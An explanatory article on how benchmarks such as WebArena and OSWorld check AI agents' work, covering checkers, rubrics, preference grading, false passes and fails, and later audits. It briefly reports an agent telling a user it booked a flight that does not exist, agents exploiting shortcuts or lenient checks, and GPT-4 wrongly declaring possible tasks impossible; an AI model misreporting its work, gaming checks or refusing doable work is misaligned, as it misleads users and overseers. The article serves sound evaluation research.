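# Rule-based success checks and preference grading in the evaluation of AI agents

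## What it means to check an agent's work by rule

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools, a browser or a desktop to reach a stated goal, such as booking a flight, editing a spreadsheet or repairing a program. Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. Often the method is a checker, a program that applies fixed rules to the agent's answer, or to the files and databases it has changed, and always returns the same verdict for the same input. WebArena (tasks on websites), OSWorld (tasks on a desktop computer) and SWE-bench (repairs to software) rely mainly on checkers. Other benchmarks, especially those for professional work, use written criteria or comparisons between two results, because code can check only part of what makes such work good.

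### One request from start to finish

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) contains 812 tasks for agents on self-hosted versions of common kinds of website. One task is to post a question asking "whether I need a car in NYC" on a forum that resembles Reddit and has a separate section for New York.

A person would find that section, open the form for a new post, write the question and submit it. An agent does roughly the same. At each step it receives the current page, as a screenshot or a text list of the page's elements, and takes one action, such as clicking a button, typing some words or going to an address. The cycle repeats with the updated page until the agent stops.

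The environment is everything the agent acts in: the websites, applications, files and data, including the user accounts and the posts already on the forum. Zhou and colleagues describe it with a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations and a transition function *T*. If the forum is in state *s* and the agent takes action *a*, the next state is *s*′ = *T*(*s*, *a*). The agent never sees all of *s*, only an observation, which is the page in its browser and not the database behind it.

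Each run leaves a trajectory and a final state. The trajectory is the full record of the agent's actions and what it saw at each step. The final state is the condition of files, databases and applications when the agent stops, in this case a forum database with or without a new post. What the agent says in the trajectory may not match the final state. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent tells the user that it has booked a flight, but the run succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. Some tasks change nothing and only require an answer, such as the date of the user's last shampoo order, so the checker examines that answer.

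### Comparing actions with a recording

Many earlier benchmarks graded the agent's trajectory by comparing its actions with one recording of a person doing the same task. This method is called action matching. *Mind2Web* (2023), a dataset of tasks on real websites, applies it strictly. Each recorded step pairs an element on the page with an operation, such as clicking or typing specific text. The agent receives the task, the page and the correct actions so far, and must predict the next action. A step succeeds only if both the element and the operation are correct, and a task succeeds only if every step does.

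A phone or a public website generally gives no signal that a task is complete, and a person who watches agents in real time has to pay constant attention and still makes mistakes. *Android in the Wild* (2023), a large dataset of recorded phone use, offers action matching as a cheaper, reproducible, but less accurate substitute. Its rules are fairly loose. Two taps match if they land within 14% of the screen's size from each other, or within the same box around a button or label after the box is enlarged to 240% of its original size. Two scrolls match if they run along the same axis.

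Accuracy is lost mostly because a task can have several good routes. On the forum, an agent can reach the New York section through the list of sections, through the search box or by typing the address, and it can write the title and body in either order. All these routes produce the same post, but an agent that types the address will fail at the first step if the recording began with a click on the list. *Android in the Wild* gives a smaller example, in which action matching treats the phone's own back button and an app's back button as different even though they do much the same thing. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) describes a model that took a more direct route than the annotated one. Agents also explore, take wrong turns and recover, so a successful trajectory looks quite unlike a clean demonstration.

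*Mind2Web* uses saved copies of websites, so an action that nobody took during recording has no saved result and the task fails at once, even if the action would have worked on the live site. Requiring every step to match the recording also compounds small disagreements. A typical task has about seven actions, and an agent that independently matched each with a probability of 90% would match all seven less than half the time, although some of its mismatches might be good choices.

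Researchers have tried to fix action matching by making it less strict. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2025), which covers agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes one measure that checks whether the reference actions occur in the right order and allows extra ones in between. Another requires only that the trajectory pass through certain critical states. With both measures, an annotator still has to foresee what every good route has in common. Action matching is still useful for diagnosis because it can show which kinds of action an agent gets wrong.

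### Where grading by result came from

Researchers working on database queries and program writing had met the same difficulty earlier. Two queries in SQL, the standard language for databases, can look quite different yet return identical rows. *Seq2SQL* (Zhong, Xiong and Socher, 2017) therefore reported two scores for a system that turns questions into queries. As defined in *SQLNet* (2017), logical-form accuracy compares the query's text with that of a reference query, while execution accuracy runs both queries and compares what they return.

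Running the query can still lead to errors. In *Spider*, a later collection of database questions, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) noted that exact matching can reject a correct query with an unfamiliar structure, and that execution can accept a wrong query that happens to return the right result. If the correct answer is an empty value, for instance, many wrong queries will return it. They suggested using the two measures to complement each other.

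The evaluation of code generation changed in a similar way. The usual score was BLEU, a machine translation metric that measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference. *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (2020) proposed checking instead whether a translated function gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued for checking the behavior of programs written from a description too. They reasoned that no reference solution can represent the many programs that behave identically, and that human developers already judge code by whether it passes unit tests. These are small programs that run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones.

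Zhou and colleagues cite both the database work and the code work to support grading web tasks by functional correctness, meaning whether the agent achieved the requested result, whatever path it took. Web tasks differ from code, however, because a tester can run a function on as many inputs as there is time to write, while a run on a website leaves only one final state to check. This is closer to the case of Yu and colleagues, with one database and one returned result, and the same kind of coincidence can occur.

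### Three ways of grading the same post

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a field that now uses deterministic checks, rubrics and preferences. The forum post can illustrate all three.

WebArena's checker finds the latest post and tests whether its address belongs to the New York section and whether its text contains "a car in NYC". It doesn't test tone, so a rude post and a polite one get the same result.

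A rubric is a list of written criteria, usually weighted, and a person or a model judge marks each as met or unmet. A model judge is a language model that grades an answer, a trajectory or a deliverable (the file or files an agent hands over). A rubric for the post might include "The post is in the New York section", "The post asks whether a car is necessary" and "The post gives enough detail about the trip for a useful reply". Code could perhaps test the first two criteria, but could not easily test the third.

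In preference grading, a person or a model judge compares posts from two agents and picks the better one. Nobody has to write down in advance what "better" means, which helps when experts can recognise good work more easily than they can define it.

According to Anthropic, grading by code is fast, cheap and easy to debug, but it can wrongly fail an agent that does something valid the author of the check did not expect. Model judges handle open-ended work better, but their verdicts can vary, and teams need to calibrate them against the verdicts of human experts, who are slow and expensive.

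Checkers and rubrics give absolute scores, which describe one result without comparing it to others. The simplest is the success rate, the share of tasks that an agent passes in full. If tasks have several separately scored conditions, or checkpoints, a benchmark can also report a partial score, which is the fraction of each task's total checkpoint weight that the agent earned, averaged over tasks. Suppose an agent attempts two tasks with two equally weighted checkpoints each. It completes the first, but in the second it posts the right question in the wrong section of the forum, when the user needed it in the New York section. Its success rate is 50% and its partial score is 75%. The partial score distinguishes a near miss from no progress, but it also gives credit for a task the agent did not complete.

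Preference grading gives relative scores. If one agent's posts win 70 of 100 comparisons with another's, its win rate against that opponent is 70%. That rate doesn't measure whether either agent's posts are good enough to use, and it may well fall against a stronger opponent even if the posts stay the same. Dücker and colleagues associate pairwise grading with leaderboards, whose purpose is ranking. Absolute grades can also serve as the reward signal in training when software can produce them.

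### What "deterministic" can mean

People who call a benchmark deterministic may be talking about the checker, the environment or the agent.

A deterministic checker always returns the same verdict for the same input. This consistency is valuable but easily mistaken for accuracy. If the required phrase in the forum check had been mistyped as "a car in NCY", the checker would reject every correct post. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) notes, in the terms of psychological testing, that a single fixed rule has no second rater, so there is no agreement between raters to measure. Repeating the check shows only that the program hasn't changed. Verdicts can also vary when a checker runs software whose behaviour depends on timing. Programmers call such tests flaky, and the checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025)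 includes a requirement to prevent them.

A deterministic environment starts every run from the same state and responds to the same action in the same way. WebArena includes scripts that restore its websites to a fixed starting point. It avoids live websites because their content changes and their tests for blocking bots interfere with evaluation. Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the environment when the benchmark comes out and clearing all leftovers between tasks. Leftovers can make even a well-designed check give the wrong result. For example, if the task is to post a question about cars and one from the previous run is still on the forum, a checker that looks up the latest post could find it and pass an agent that did nothing.

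Agents are generally not deterministic, meaning that they do not behave identically on every run, so Anthropic recommends several runs per task. An agent with an independent 75% chance of passing a task on each run has about a 42% chance of passing three times in a row (0.75³) and about a 98% chance of passing at least once in three tries (1 − 0.25³). Benchmark designers can aim for a checker that gives the same verdict on the same result and an environment that resets between runs, but the agent's variation is part of what they are measuring.

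### Wrong verdicts and their causes

A false pass is a run counted as a success although the agent did not do the task, and a false fail is a run counted as a failure although the agent did it acceptably. The forum check could produce both. A post in the New York section that reads "Nobody needs a car in NYC" would pass because it contains the required phrase, although it is not a question. A post that reads "Will I need to rent a vehicle in New York?" would fail because it lacks the phrase.

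These are flaws in the checker, because its rule does not correspond to success at the task. Zhu and colleagues call this correspondence outcome validity. They distinguish it from task validity, which holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. Suppose the agent's account has no permission to post in the New York section. Every agent will fail, and the checker will correctly mark each attempt as a failure. Rewriting the checker will not help, because the flaw is in the task. A task can also contain a shortcut, such as a file the agent can open that holds the expected answer. The agent may then produce a correct result and correctly pass without having the ability being tested.

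Zhu and colleagues compare the verdict with the agent's ability, so they also use "false negative" and "false positive" for the effects of impossible tasks and shortcuts. False pass and false fail, as defined above, compare the verdict only with what happened in the run. This narrower sense is more useful for repairing a benchmark because it separates a checker that misjudges results from a task that measures the wrong thing.

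Some cases fall between the two. Anthropic mentions tasks that ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests check only one location. An agent that saves a working script elsewhere fails through no fault of its own, and whoever wrote the task could fix either the instruction or the test. The "rent a vehicle" post is a similar case. The question is in quotation marks in the request, so a strict reader might say that the agent had to use those words and that the failure is fair. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts in the subject would independently reach the same verdict, and it's not obvious that this task meets that standard.

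Anthropic and Zhu and colleagues recommend keeping a known correct solution for each task and running it through the checker. If the solution passes, the task is possible and the checker accepts at least one right answer. The checker may still reject other right answers or accept wrong ones. To find wrong answers that it accepts, a benchmark's author has to submit wrong results, starting with the result of doing nothing.

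## How WebArena checks answers and website state

WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates (requests with blanks to fill in), an average of 3.3 tasks per template. One template asks the agent to create an account on one site that is identical to the user's account on another, and Zhou and colleagues turned it into several tasks by naming different pairs of sites. Tasks from the same template can differ considerably in difficulty. For example, "Fork metaseq" requires copying a single software project, while "Fork all repos from Facebook", from the same template, requires copying every project the company keeps on the site.

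The websites run on open-source software and hold data from real ones. They include a shop with about 90,000 products, a forum with 127,390 posts, a GitLab site for hosting code, the administration pages of an online store, a map and an offline copy of Wikipedia. The agent starts out logged in as a user with a history, such as a shopper who has placed more than 35 orders in two years. Each site comes as a Docker image, a package that contains the website's code, its database and any other software it needs. To reset a site, a tester deletes the running copy and starts a new one from the image, which takes between a few seconds and a minute.

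### Answers in words

For a task that asks for information, the checker uses one of three functions to compare the agent's answer, *â*, with a reference answer, *a*\*, and returns 1 or 0. Two people worked out each reference answer, and a third settled any disagreement.

WebArena's strictest answer check, `exact_match`, returns 1 only if the agent's answer is identical to the reference answer. It suits answers with one standard form, such as the name of the customer with the most cancellations ("Samantha Jones"). `must_include` returns 1 if the agent's answer contains the reference answer anywhere, so the agent can put the facts in a sentence or list them in any order.

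Some answers can be worded in too many ways for either function to check reliably. One task asks the agent to compare the walking and driving times between two places on the map. The walk takes 2 hours 58 minutes and the drive takes 21 minutes. An agent could reasonably write the walking time as "2:58" or "2 hour 58 minutes", and an answer that swapped the two times would still contain both. For such tasks, `fuzzy_match` sends the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer to GPT-4, and instructs it to grade as a teacher would and allow for different wording. GPT-4 replies "correct", "incorrect" or "partially correct", and only "correct" earns the point.

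The original WebArena was not wholly deterministic because a language model judged some of the answers, so a score depends partly on which model is used. *Surfer 2* (2025) used a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges, so part of its WebArena score comes from a different grader than the one used in 2023.

The two functions that involve no model can give wrong verdicts too. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the agent has to find the name and email address of the customer whose phone number is 8015551212. The checker runs `must_include` twice, once for "Sean Miller" and once for "sean@gmail.com", and the agent passes if its answer contains both. Two invented answers illustrate the possible errors:

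- **Wrongly accepted:** "Sean Miller, sean@gmail.com.au". The address is wrong, but it contains the right one.
- **Wrongly rejected:** "Miller, Sean (sean@gmail.com)". Both facts are right, but the words "Sean Miller" never appear in that order.

### Pages and changes to a site

Other tasks ask the agent to open a particular page or to change something on a site. To check whether the agent opened the right page, the checker can compare the agent's final address with the expected one. When the user asks to see the merge requests (proposed code changes) assigned to them, the agent passes if it ends on the GitLab address that lists merge requests for that username.

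To check a change to the website, the checker first finds the content that the agent was supposed to create or edit, using code that Zhou and colleagues call a locator. Depending on what is feasible, the locator may query the site's database, call the site's API (an interface for other programs), or run a short script that selects one element of a page. The checker then tests the content for certain keywords, again using `exact_match` or `must_include`.

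In the "car in NYC" task, the locator opens the latest post and runs one line of JavaScript to copy its text for the keyword test. The required phrase doesn't reliably show whether a post fulfills the request. For example, the hypothetical post "Selling a car in NYC, $4,000" would wrongly pass, although it's an advertisement, and "Do I need a car in New York City?" would wrongly fail because it spells out the city's name.

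A locator can also fetch the wrong content. If an agent posted the right question and then added a second post about its travel dates, a locator that fetches the latest post would return the second one, and the keyword test would probably fail even if its keywords were right.

### Impossible tasks and the "N/A" reply

Some WebArena tasks have no solution. "Tell me the contact number of OneStopShop" is one, because the shop's website doesn't give a phone number. Others are impossible because the user lacks permission or the site lacks the necessary feature. Zhou and colleagues included these tasks to see whether agents would invent an answer, and the expected reply is "N/A" or something equivalent.

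The 2023 WebArena paper shows how much impossible tasks can affect a score. GPT-4 completed 11.70% of all tasks when its instructions told it to answer "N/A" if it believed a task was impossible. Without that instruction, it completed 14.41%, the best result in the paper.

When Zhou and colleagues removed the prompt line telling GPT-4 to answer "N/A" if it believed a task was impossible, it correctly identified fewer of the 36 impossible tasks (16, down from 28) but completed more of the 776 possible ones (101, up from 67). These counts are calculated from the published percentages. With the line in place, GPT-4 had been giving up too early, wrongly calling 54.9% of the possible tasks impossible.

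But the same line raised the score of GPT-3.5, a weaker model, from 6.16% to 8.75%. The difference was 21 tasks, 18 of them impossible, so most of the apparent improvement came from answering "N/A" more often. An agent that gave this answer to every request would score about 4.4% without visiting a page, close to the 5.05% scored by Google's text-bison-001, the weakest model in the paper.

Five computer science graduate students attempted one WebArena task from each of 170 templates. They scored 78.24%, took 110 seconds per task on average, and recognised every impossible task. About half of their failures came from misreading the request (giving a distance when asked for a travel time, for example) or from leaving an answer or a form incomplete. A more careful group could presumably have scored higher under the same checks.

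### Successes that the checker missed

A more recent audit gives an idea of how often the original checker marks good work as failed. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 165 tasks from WebArena in four set-ups, with a limit of either 15 or 25 actions and with or without written guidance on how to do the task. They then reviewed every run that the checker had failed, looking first at the state of the website and then at screenshots and the agent's answer.

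In each set-up, Gan and colleagues found between 9 and 14 failed runs in which the agent had done the task. Counting these runs as successes raised the success rates by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. The checker had missed between 15.5% and 24.6% of the successes they confirmed. Common causes were correct answers in the wrong format, changes that the final rule did not detect, and runs in which the agent got a valid result but then ended in a way that the checker could not handle. They reviewed only failed runs, so their audit doesn't measure how many passes were wrong.

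These errors affected the four set-ups unevenly. Without the written guidance, GPT-5.5 passed 49 tasks with a limit of 15 actions and 43 with a limit of 25. After the review, the totals were 58 and 57. Checker errors caused nearly all of the original gap, so the raw scores would have misled anyone who used them to choose a limit.

### What WebArena Verified changed

In December 2025 researchers presented a corrected version of the benchmark at a workshop. El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues (2025), in *WebArena Verified*, audited all 812 tasks, repaired checks that did not match the request and clarified ambiguous instructions. They kept the original websites. The software company ServiceNow publishes the new version, and ServiceNow's *Evaluation* sets out how its grading differs from the original. The main changes are these:

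| What the agent had to do | WebArena (2023) | WebArena Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Give an answer | Identical text, contained text or a GPT-4 verdict | Labelled data, converted to a standard form and compared exactly |
| Open a page | Address of the page | Recorded browser request, plus the agent's own report |
| Change a site | Keywords in content fetched by a locator | Recorded browser request, plus the agent's own report |
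| Recognise an impossible task | "N/A" | A specific error code |

The agent sends a short reply in JSON, a common format for labelled data, giving the type of task it performed (retrieving, navigating or changing something), whether it succeeded, and any data it retrieved. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* gives the example of a request for monthly counts of successful orders from January to May 2023. The sample reply abbreviates some months ("Jan", "Feb") and spells out others. The checker converts every month name to the same form before comparing the reply with the reference. It also standardizes dates, currencies, web addresses and coordinates. It then requires an exact match, so an email address with an extra ".au" on the end would no longer pass.

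This works only if agents know which pieces of data to return. One original task was to give the "full address" of every US international airport within a 60 km drive of Niagara Falls, and agents understood "full address" in different ways. According to ServiceNow's *v1.0.0*, the new version is to give each airport's name, state and zip code. The same page quotes an agent's answer to the old version, which was one long postal address for the airport in Buffalo. That answer was hard to grade, and it was also incomplete because it left out Niagara Falls International Airport.

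The maintainers rewrote tasks whose answers were too open-ended for a fixed format. In one example from ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*, the agent originally had to give the main criticisms of a product, with relevant sentences from its reviews. In the new version, it has to list the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. Code can grade this version without a model judge. The task is also easier in one respect, because the agent no longer has to decide which criticisms are the main ones, so some of the gain in reliability comes from simplifying the task.

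Checks on impossible tasks also became stricter. The agent must now give the expected code, such as "not found", "permission denied" or "action not allowed". ServiceNow's *Handling of Unachievable Tasks* explains that the old "N/A" answer could earn credit after very little exploration, and estimates that an agent guessing among *M* codes would be right about one time in *M*. That estimate assumes random guessing, but "not found" is the obvious guess for a missing phone number, so an agent that explores little may do better. An agent can also now fail unfairly if it correctly finds that a task is impossible but chooses a different code from the one the task's author expected.

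Requiring the agent to state what it did is meant to prevent another kind of false pass. Under the old rules, an agent could misunderstand a request to open a page, search the page for data, fail to find it and still pass because it had ended on the right page. An agent could also pass because it happened to be on that page when it ran out of steps. WebArena Verified fails both runs. This is debatable by the standard of functional correctness, because the user did get the page they asked for, but the new rule also tests whether the agent knew that it had finished.

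### Checking network traffic

The change with the widest effect in WebArena Verified is that the checker uses a log of network traffic to determine what happened on a site. When a person clicks a link or submits a form, the browser sends a request to the web server, which responds with a status number, such as 200 for success or 404 for a missing page. WebArena Verified saves these exchanges in a standard log called a HAR file, and the checker searches it for a request that matches the task. According to ServiceNow's *NetworkEventEvaluator*, the checker can compare the address, the type of request, the submitted form data, the server's status number and the headers, which are extra details sent by the browser.

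This solves a practical problem with locators, which often depend on a page's layout and stop working when the site changes. It also lets evaluators grade a run offline from the saved log and the agent's reply, although the agent still needs live websites during the run. If someone later finds a mistake in a check, they can correct it and regrade old runs without repeating them. Each result also records checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents) for the checker and the task data, so readers can tell whether two scores come from the same rules.

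ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation* acknowledges that the log cannot show whether certain text appears on a page or how the page looks. The workshop paper's abstract says the checks on changes verify "backend state", but the public release infers the change from the request and the server's response, without looking in the database. This inference is usually sound, but it can fail if a server rejects a form and still returns status 200, as some web applications do. Whoever writes a check therefore has to know how the site behaves.

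A network check can also fail an agent for taking an unusual route. In one of ServiceNow's demonstrations, the agent has to open a product page, and the check requires a header showing that the agent came from the search page. An agent that typed the product's address directly would see the same page but fail the check, because its browser would not send that header. Action matching has the same weakness on a larger scale. The demonstration uses an invented shop, and a check doesn't have to include headers.

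A more serious problem is that WebArena Verified can fail agents that complete a task without using a browser. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent called Baya that works through the sites' APIs. Baya can create the requested forum post but still fail the run, because it doesn't send the browser request that WebArena Verified looks for. Its developers kept the corrected wording of the tasks but went back to WebArena's older method of inspecting the result. That method checks only the site's final state, which helps when agents can reach the right result in ways the check's author did not expect.

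### The 11% figure and the two Hard subsets

El hattami and colleagues report that WebArena Verified "reduces false negatives by approximately 11%" for the one baseline agent they evaluated. Read literally, this means that the number of successful runs wrongly marked as failures fell by about 11%. If an agent completed 100 tasks and the old checker wrongly failed 30 of them, the new checker would wrongly fail about 27. People sometimes use the same wording for a drop of 11 percentage points in the error rate, which would leave 19 wrong failures, and the abstract does not rule out that reading.

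On either reading, the number is not an 11% rise in the agent's success rate, and it doesn't cover false passes. It also comes from a single agent, and the effect must depend on the agent. The old text comparison is unlikely to misgrade an agent that always replies with a bare name or number, so the new format makes less difference for it than for an agent that answers in full sentences.

WebArena Verified also has a subset of difficult tasks, called Hard, for cheaper testing, but sources give different sizes for it. The workshop paper describes 137 tasks and a cost reduction of 83%, which is the share of the 812 tasks left out. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, the page for the downloadable package, gives 258 tasks for version 1.2.3, as does the public documentation. A score on "WebArena Verified Hard" is hard to interpret unless the people reporting it state which subset they used.

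### Current scores

Steel.dev, which tracks published results on the original WebArena, ranks an agent called WebTactix first with 74.3%. WebTactix completed 594 of 799 tasks, after its developers left out 13 that they marked "N/A". Its score over all 812 tasks is 73.2%. The agent from *OpAgent* (2026) is second with 71.6%. Its developers gave it a set of tips they had written for each website, so its score partly measures the tips, though this is a legitimate way to build a product for known sites. The ten highest entries all date from February 2026 or earlier, so the ranking is a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

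The best published score on WebArena Verified appears to be 73.9%, or 600 of 812 tasks, by the largest model in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (November 2026). That model completed 274 of the 374 tasks that change something on a site, a similar rate of 73.3%. In March, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* had reported 67.3% for GPT-5.4 and 65.4% for the earlier GPT-5.2.

The NorthCUA score comes from one run of the benchmark. If the tasks were independent, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 3 points on either side of it. They are not fully independent, because an agent that can handle one task from a template is more likely to handle the others. El Hattami and colleagues therefore also report an average that gives each template equal weight, however many tasks it has, and they give confidence intervals.

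The students' 78.24% and the model's 73.9% don't show whether people are still ahead, because the students did 170 tasks under the old checks and the model did 812 under the new ones. The number of tasks also varies among agents. *Web$hell* (2026) covers only 789 of the 812 because its team could not download the Wikipedia data, and Baya's developers used 581, leaving out tasks that span several sites.

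*WebArena-Pro* (2026) is a separate benchmark from WebArena and covers fields such as travel, design and business operations. Two newer general-purpose models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each completed 62.3% of its tasks within 50 steps, using their own companies' coding agents.

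## How OSWorld checks the state of a computer

WebArena's checkers only have to inspect websites. A desktop computer keeps its state in many more places, including documents, settings files, browser cookies and windows with unsaved work, and every program stores it differently. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, and 134 functions for checking the results. By the paper's count, WebArena has five.

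The tasks use the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird email program, the VLC media player, the VS Code editor, the GIMP image editor, LibreOffice's programs for documents, spreadsheets and slides, and the operating system's own tools. In 101 tasks, the agent must use more than one program. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours building the benchmark, including about two hours per task on the checker.

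### A spreadsheet task from start to verdict

In one task, the user wants the agent to update a bookkeeping spreadsheet with recent transactions from a folder of receipts. A task file in JSON holds the request, the setup steps and the settings for the checker. The run then goes as follows:

1. The benchmark's software starts a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running inside a real one, and returns it to a snapshot, a saved copy of its whole state.
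2. The setup script downloads `my_bookkeeping.xlsx` and pictures of the receipts, then opens the spreadsheet in LibreOffice Calc.
3. The agent acts step by step, as in WebArena, but it sees the whole screen (as a screenshot, a text description or both) and controls the mouse and keyboard with short pieces of code. It ends the run by sending DONE or FAIL, or by running out of steps (the limit was 15 in the 2024 tests).
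4. Post-run steps prepare the evidence. Here they begin by bringing the spreadsheet's window to the front.
5. Getter functions fetch the evidence. One copies the agent's spreadsheet out of the virtual machine, and another downloads a reference file, `my_bookkeeping_gold.xlsx`, which contains the expected entries.
6. A metric function called `compare_table` compares the two files and returns the score.

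The getters return whole files, but the metric compares only certain ranges of cells, starting with A1 to A8, in Sheet1 of the agent's file and Sheet1 of the reference. The rule type is "fuzzy", so the comparison can allow for small differences. Whether the agent typed the amounts by hand or wrote a script to enter them doesn't affect the result. But because the position of the entries matters, an agent that listed the right transactions in an unexpected order could fail, even if the user would not have minded.

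Post-run steps handle edits that are visible on the screen but not yet saved to the file, a problem that websites rarely have. A task file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, shows the usual remedy. After the agent has edited a document in LibreOffice Writer, the evaluation software activates the window, waits half a second and presses Ctrl+S. It then fetches the document and checks its tab stops. This avoids failing an agent for not saving a correct edit, but it also means that a pass isn't evidence that the agent saved its work.

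### Evidence from other programs

Some tasks produce no document to compare. When a user asks the agent to remove any cookies that Amazon has saved, the getter returns the browser's stored cookies and the metric checks that none belong to `.amazon.com`. An agent that deleted every cookie in the browser would also pass the simplified script that Xie and colleagues print, although the user would then have to log in again on many other sites.

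Other programs need other getters, as Xie and colleagues describe in their appendix:

| Program | Evidence the getter can fetch | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice | The finished document, spreadsheet or slides | The file matches a reference |
| Chrome | Cookies, open pages and their code | Amazon's cookies are gone |
| Thunderbird | Files in the user's profile, or text in an open window | A draft has the right recipients |
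| VS Code | The settings file, or data from a purpose-built extension | A setting has the right value |
| GIMP | The edited image, or the program's settings files | The image matches a reference |

The Thunderbird example relies on the accessibility tree, a description of windows, buttons and text that the operating system provides for tools such as screen readers. The checker can use it to read the addresses in an email that the agent has written but not sent.

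An agent scores 1 or 0 on most tasks. The scoring rule also allows a fraction for a partly achieved goal, so a published OSWorld "success rate" may include a little partial credit.

### Tasks with several right results, or none

Suppose a user asks an agent to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, which are separated by an empty line. If the agent selects both paragraphs together, it also changes the spacing of the empty line, which doesn't happen if it selects them one at a time. The resulting files differ, but both are acceptable.

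XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains OSWorld, deals with some of these cases by storing several reference results. An agent gets full marks if its result satisfies any one of them, according to the lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). The metric scores the result against each reference, and the highest score becomes the task's score. In one such task, the agent has to join two tables but isn't told what to do with the second header row. When there are too many acceptable results to list, the metric needs some tolerance instead, such as a range of colours that count as green.

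Thirty of the 369 tasks, or 8.1%, are infeasible, usually because the user wants something that the program can't do. An agent scores 1 on these tasks if it sends the FAIL action and 0 otherwise, so an agent that sent FAIL in reply to every request would score 8.1% overall. Xie and colleagues tested 26 combinations of model and input in 2024, and 21 of them scored lower than that. The best scored 12.24%. The share of infeasible tasks also varies by program. In GIMP, 10 of the 26 tasks are infeasible, so the same agent would score 38% there.

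Confirming that a task is infeasible is hard because its author has to rule out every method. XLANG Lab had marked a request to customise the background in VS Code as infeasible because the built-in options were insufficient, but agents found that an extension could do it. A few other "infeasible" tasks became possible when the agent used a second program. The maintainers responded by narrowing some instructions, for example by requiring the agent to use only GIMP's built-in features. This makes "infeasible" the correct answer, although real users seldom care which program does the work.

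### What OSWorld-Verified repaired

In July 2025, XLANG Lab released OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, after companies and research groups reported more than 300 problems. About ten people worked on the fixes for about two months. The original team had already spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks before the first release, and XLANG Lab concluded that reliable scoring takes far more work than it had expected.

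Live websites caused many of the problems. Unlike WebArena, OSWorld sends agents to some real sites, which changed their layouts, removed features or blocked the agents as bots. Tasks about hotel or campsite bookings expired when their dates passed. The maintainers replaced some sites with similar ones, routed traffic through other addresses, and changed some checks to test a page's web address instead of its code. They also added a field to each task file to estimate how likely the outside world is to change. OSWorld's *Task Examples Explanation* rates a task about saving a blog post as a PDF "medium" because the blogger might edit the post. An agent's score can therefore depend on when it was tested. If a site was blocking bots that month, the agent could fail a task that it would have passed a month earlier.

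Timing caused a second group of problems. In one task, the agent has to copy a screenshot into a document "where my cursor is located". The setup script puts the cursor on the ninth line by pressing the down key eight times, which works only if the document has finished loading. On a slow machine the key presses came too early, and the agent began from the wrong state. LibreOffice could take a minute to open for the first time on a rented cloud computer. XLANG Lab found that scores varied with the machine's performance, so two teams could test the same agent and publish different results. The lab's scripts now wait for programs to open, and if developers want a verified score, the lab runs their agent itself on a common cloud platform.

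The metrics were often too strict. Some failed a spreadsheet because of a dollar sign that didn't affect the amount, or because the agent had used a different but equivalent formula. The check on e-books multiplied the scores of its parts, so a zero on one part made the total zero. The repaired version averages the scores instead. These errors were mostly false failures, which suggests that the old version understated what agents could do.

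When a task had a fault, the maintainers usually changed only the checker, to keep old and new scores as close as possible. The two versions still apply different rules, so part of any rise in scores between them may come from the repairs. Eight tasks also use Google Drive and often fail during setup, so XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, the benchmark's official site, lets developers leave them out. An agent that completes 300 tasks would score 81.3% on the full set of 369 but 83.1% if the total were 361.

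### What Epoch AI found afterwards

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reviewed the benchmark after these repairs. One reviewer inspected every task and another checked a random sample. They judged that about 10% of the tasks still had errors that made them invalid, which they considered normal for an AI benchmark.

Some of these errors were plain mistakes. The reference answer to one calculation was 24.93, but the reviewers calculated 25.27. A search for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of the next month required the agent to set both times to noon, although the user had not mentioned a time. A checker could also be too lenient. In one task, the user finds the cells of a spreadsheet too big and wants to zoom out "a little bit" from 260%, but the checker tests only whether the zoom level has gone down. An agent that zoomed out to 10%, making the numbers too small to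 read, would pass.

With an error rate of 10%, around 36 of the 361 tasks can give one agent an advantage over another for reasons unrelated to ability, so a gap of two or three points between two agents is weak evidence that one is better. Agents can still score above 90%, because an agent can pass a task with a lenient checker and may even match a wrong reference answer.

Epoch AI also found that an agent could do about 15% of the tasks entirely in a terminal, a window for typed commands, and could replace much of the clicking in a further 30% with commands and Python scripts. For example, to fill each blank cell in a table with the value above it, an agent only has to find out which file is open and run a few lines of code. The checker is right to pass this result because the user gets the spreadsheet they asked for. But anyone who treats the score as a measure of skill with windows, menus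 and buttons will overestimate that skill in an agent that mostly writes scripts. This is an issue of what Zhu and colleagues call task validity.

Ambiguous instructions also affect the score. One task is to align the first text box on three slides to the right, centre and left. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and on two of the slides the boxes are in groups, so it isn't obvious which box is first. The two reviewers disagreed about whether the instruction was fair. An agent with perfect control of the program can fail this task by guessing wrong, although guessing what a user means is a useful skill too. Epoch AI suggests that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks, since the people in the original study passed 72%. That limit is rough, because a person can pass an ambiguous task by making the same guess as its author.

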